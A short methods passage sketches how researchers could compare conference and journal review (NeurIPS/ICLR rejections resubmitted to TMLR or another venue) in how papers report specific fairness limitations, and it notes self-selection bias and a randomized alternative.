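No study has compared the same papers under conference and journal review. Researchers could get closer by following papers that NeurIPS or ICLR rejected and that then went to either TMLR or another conference. They would match papers with similar topics and first-round scores, then count how many in each group added a specific fairness limitation, such as separate error rates, rather than a general warning. The authors would still have chosen where to resubmit, so those who chose TMLR might already have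 been more patient or more careful. To remove that difference, TMLR and a conference would have to recruit willing authors and assign their papers to one or the other at random.
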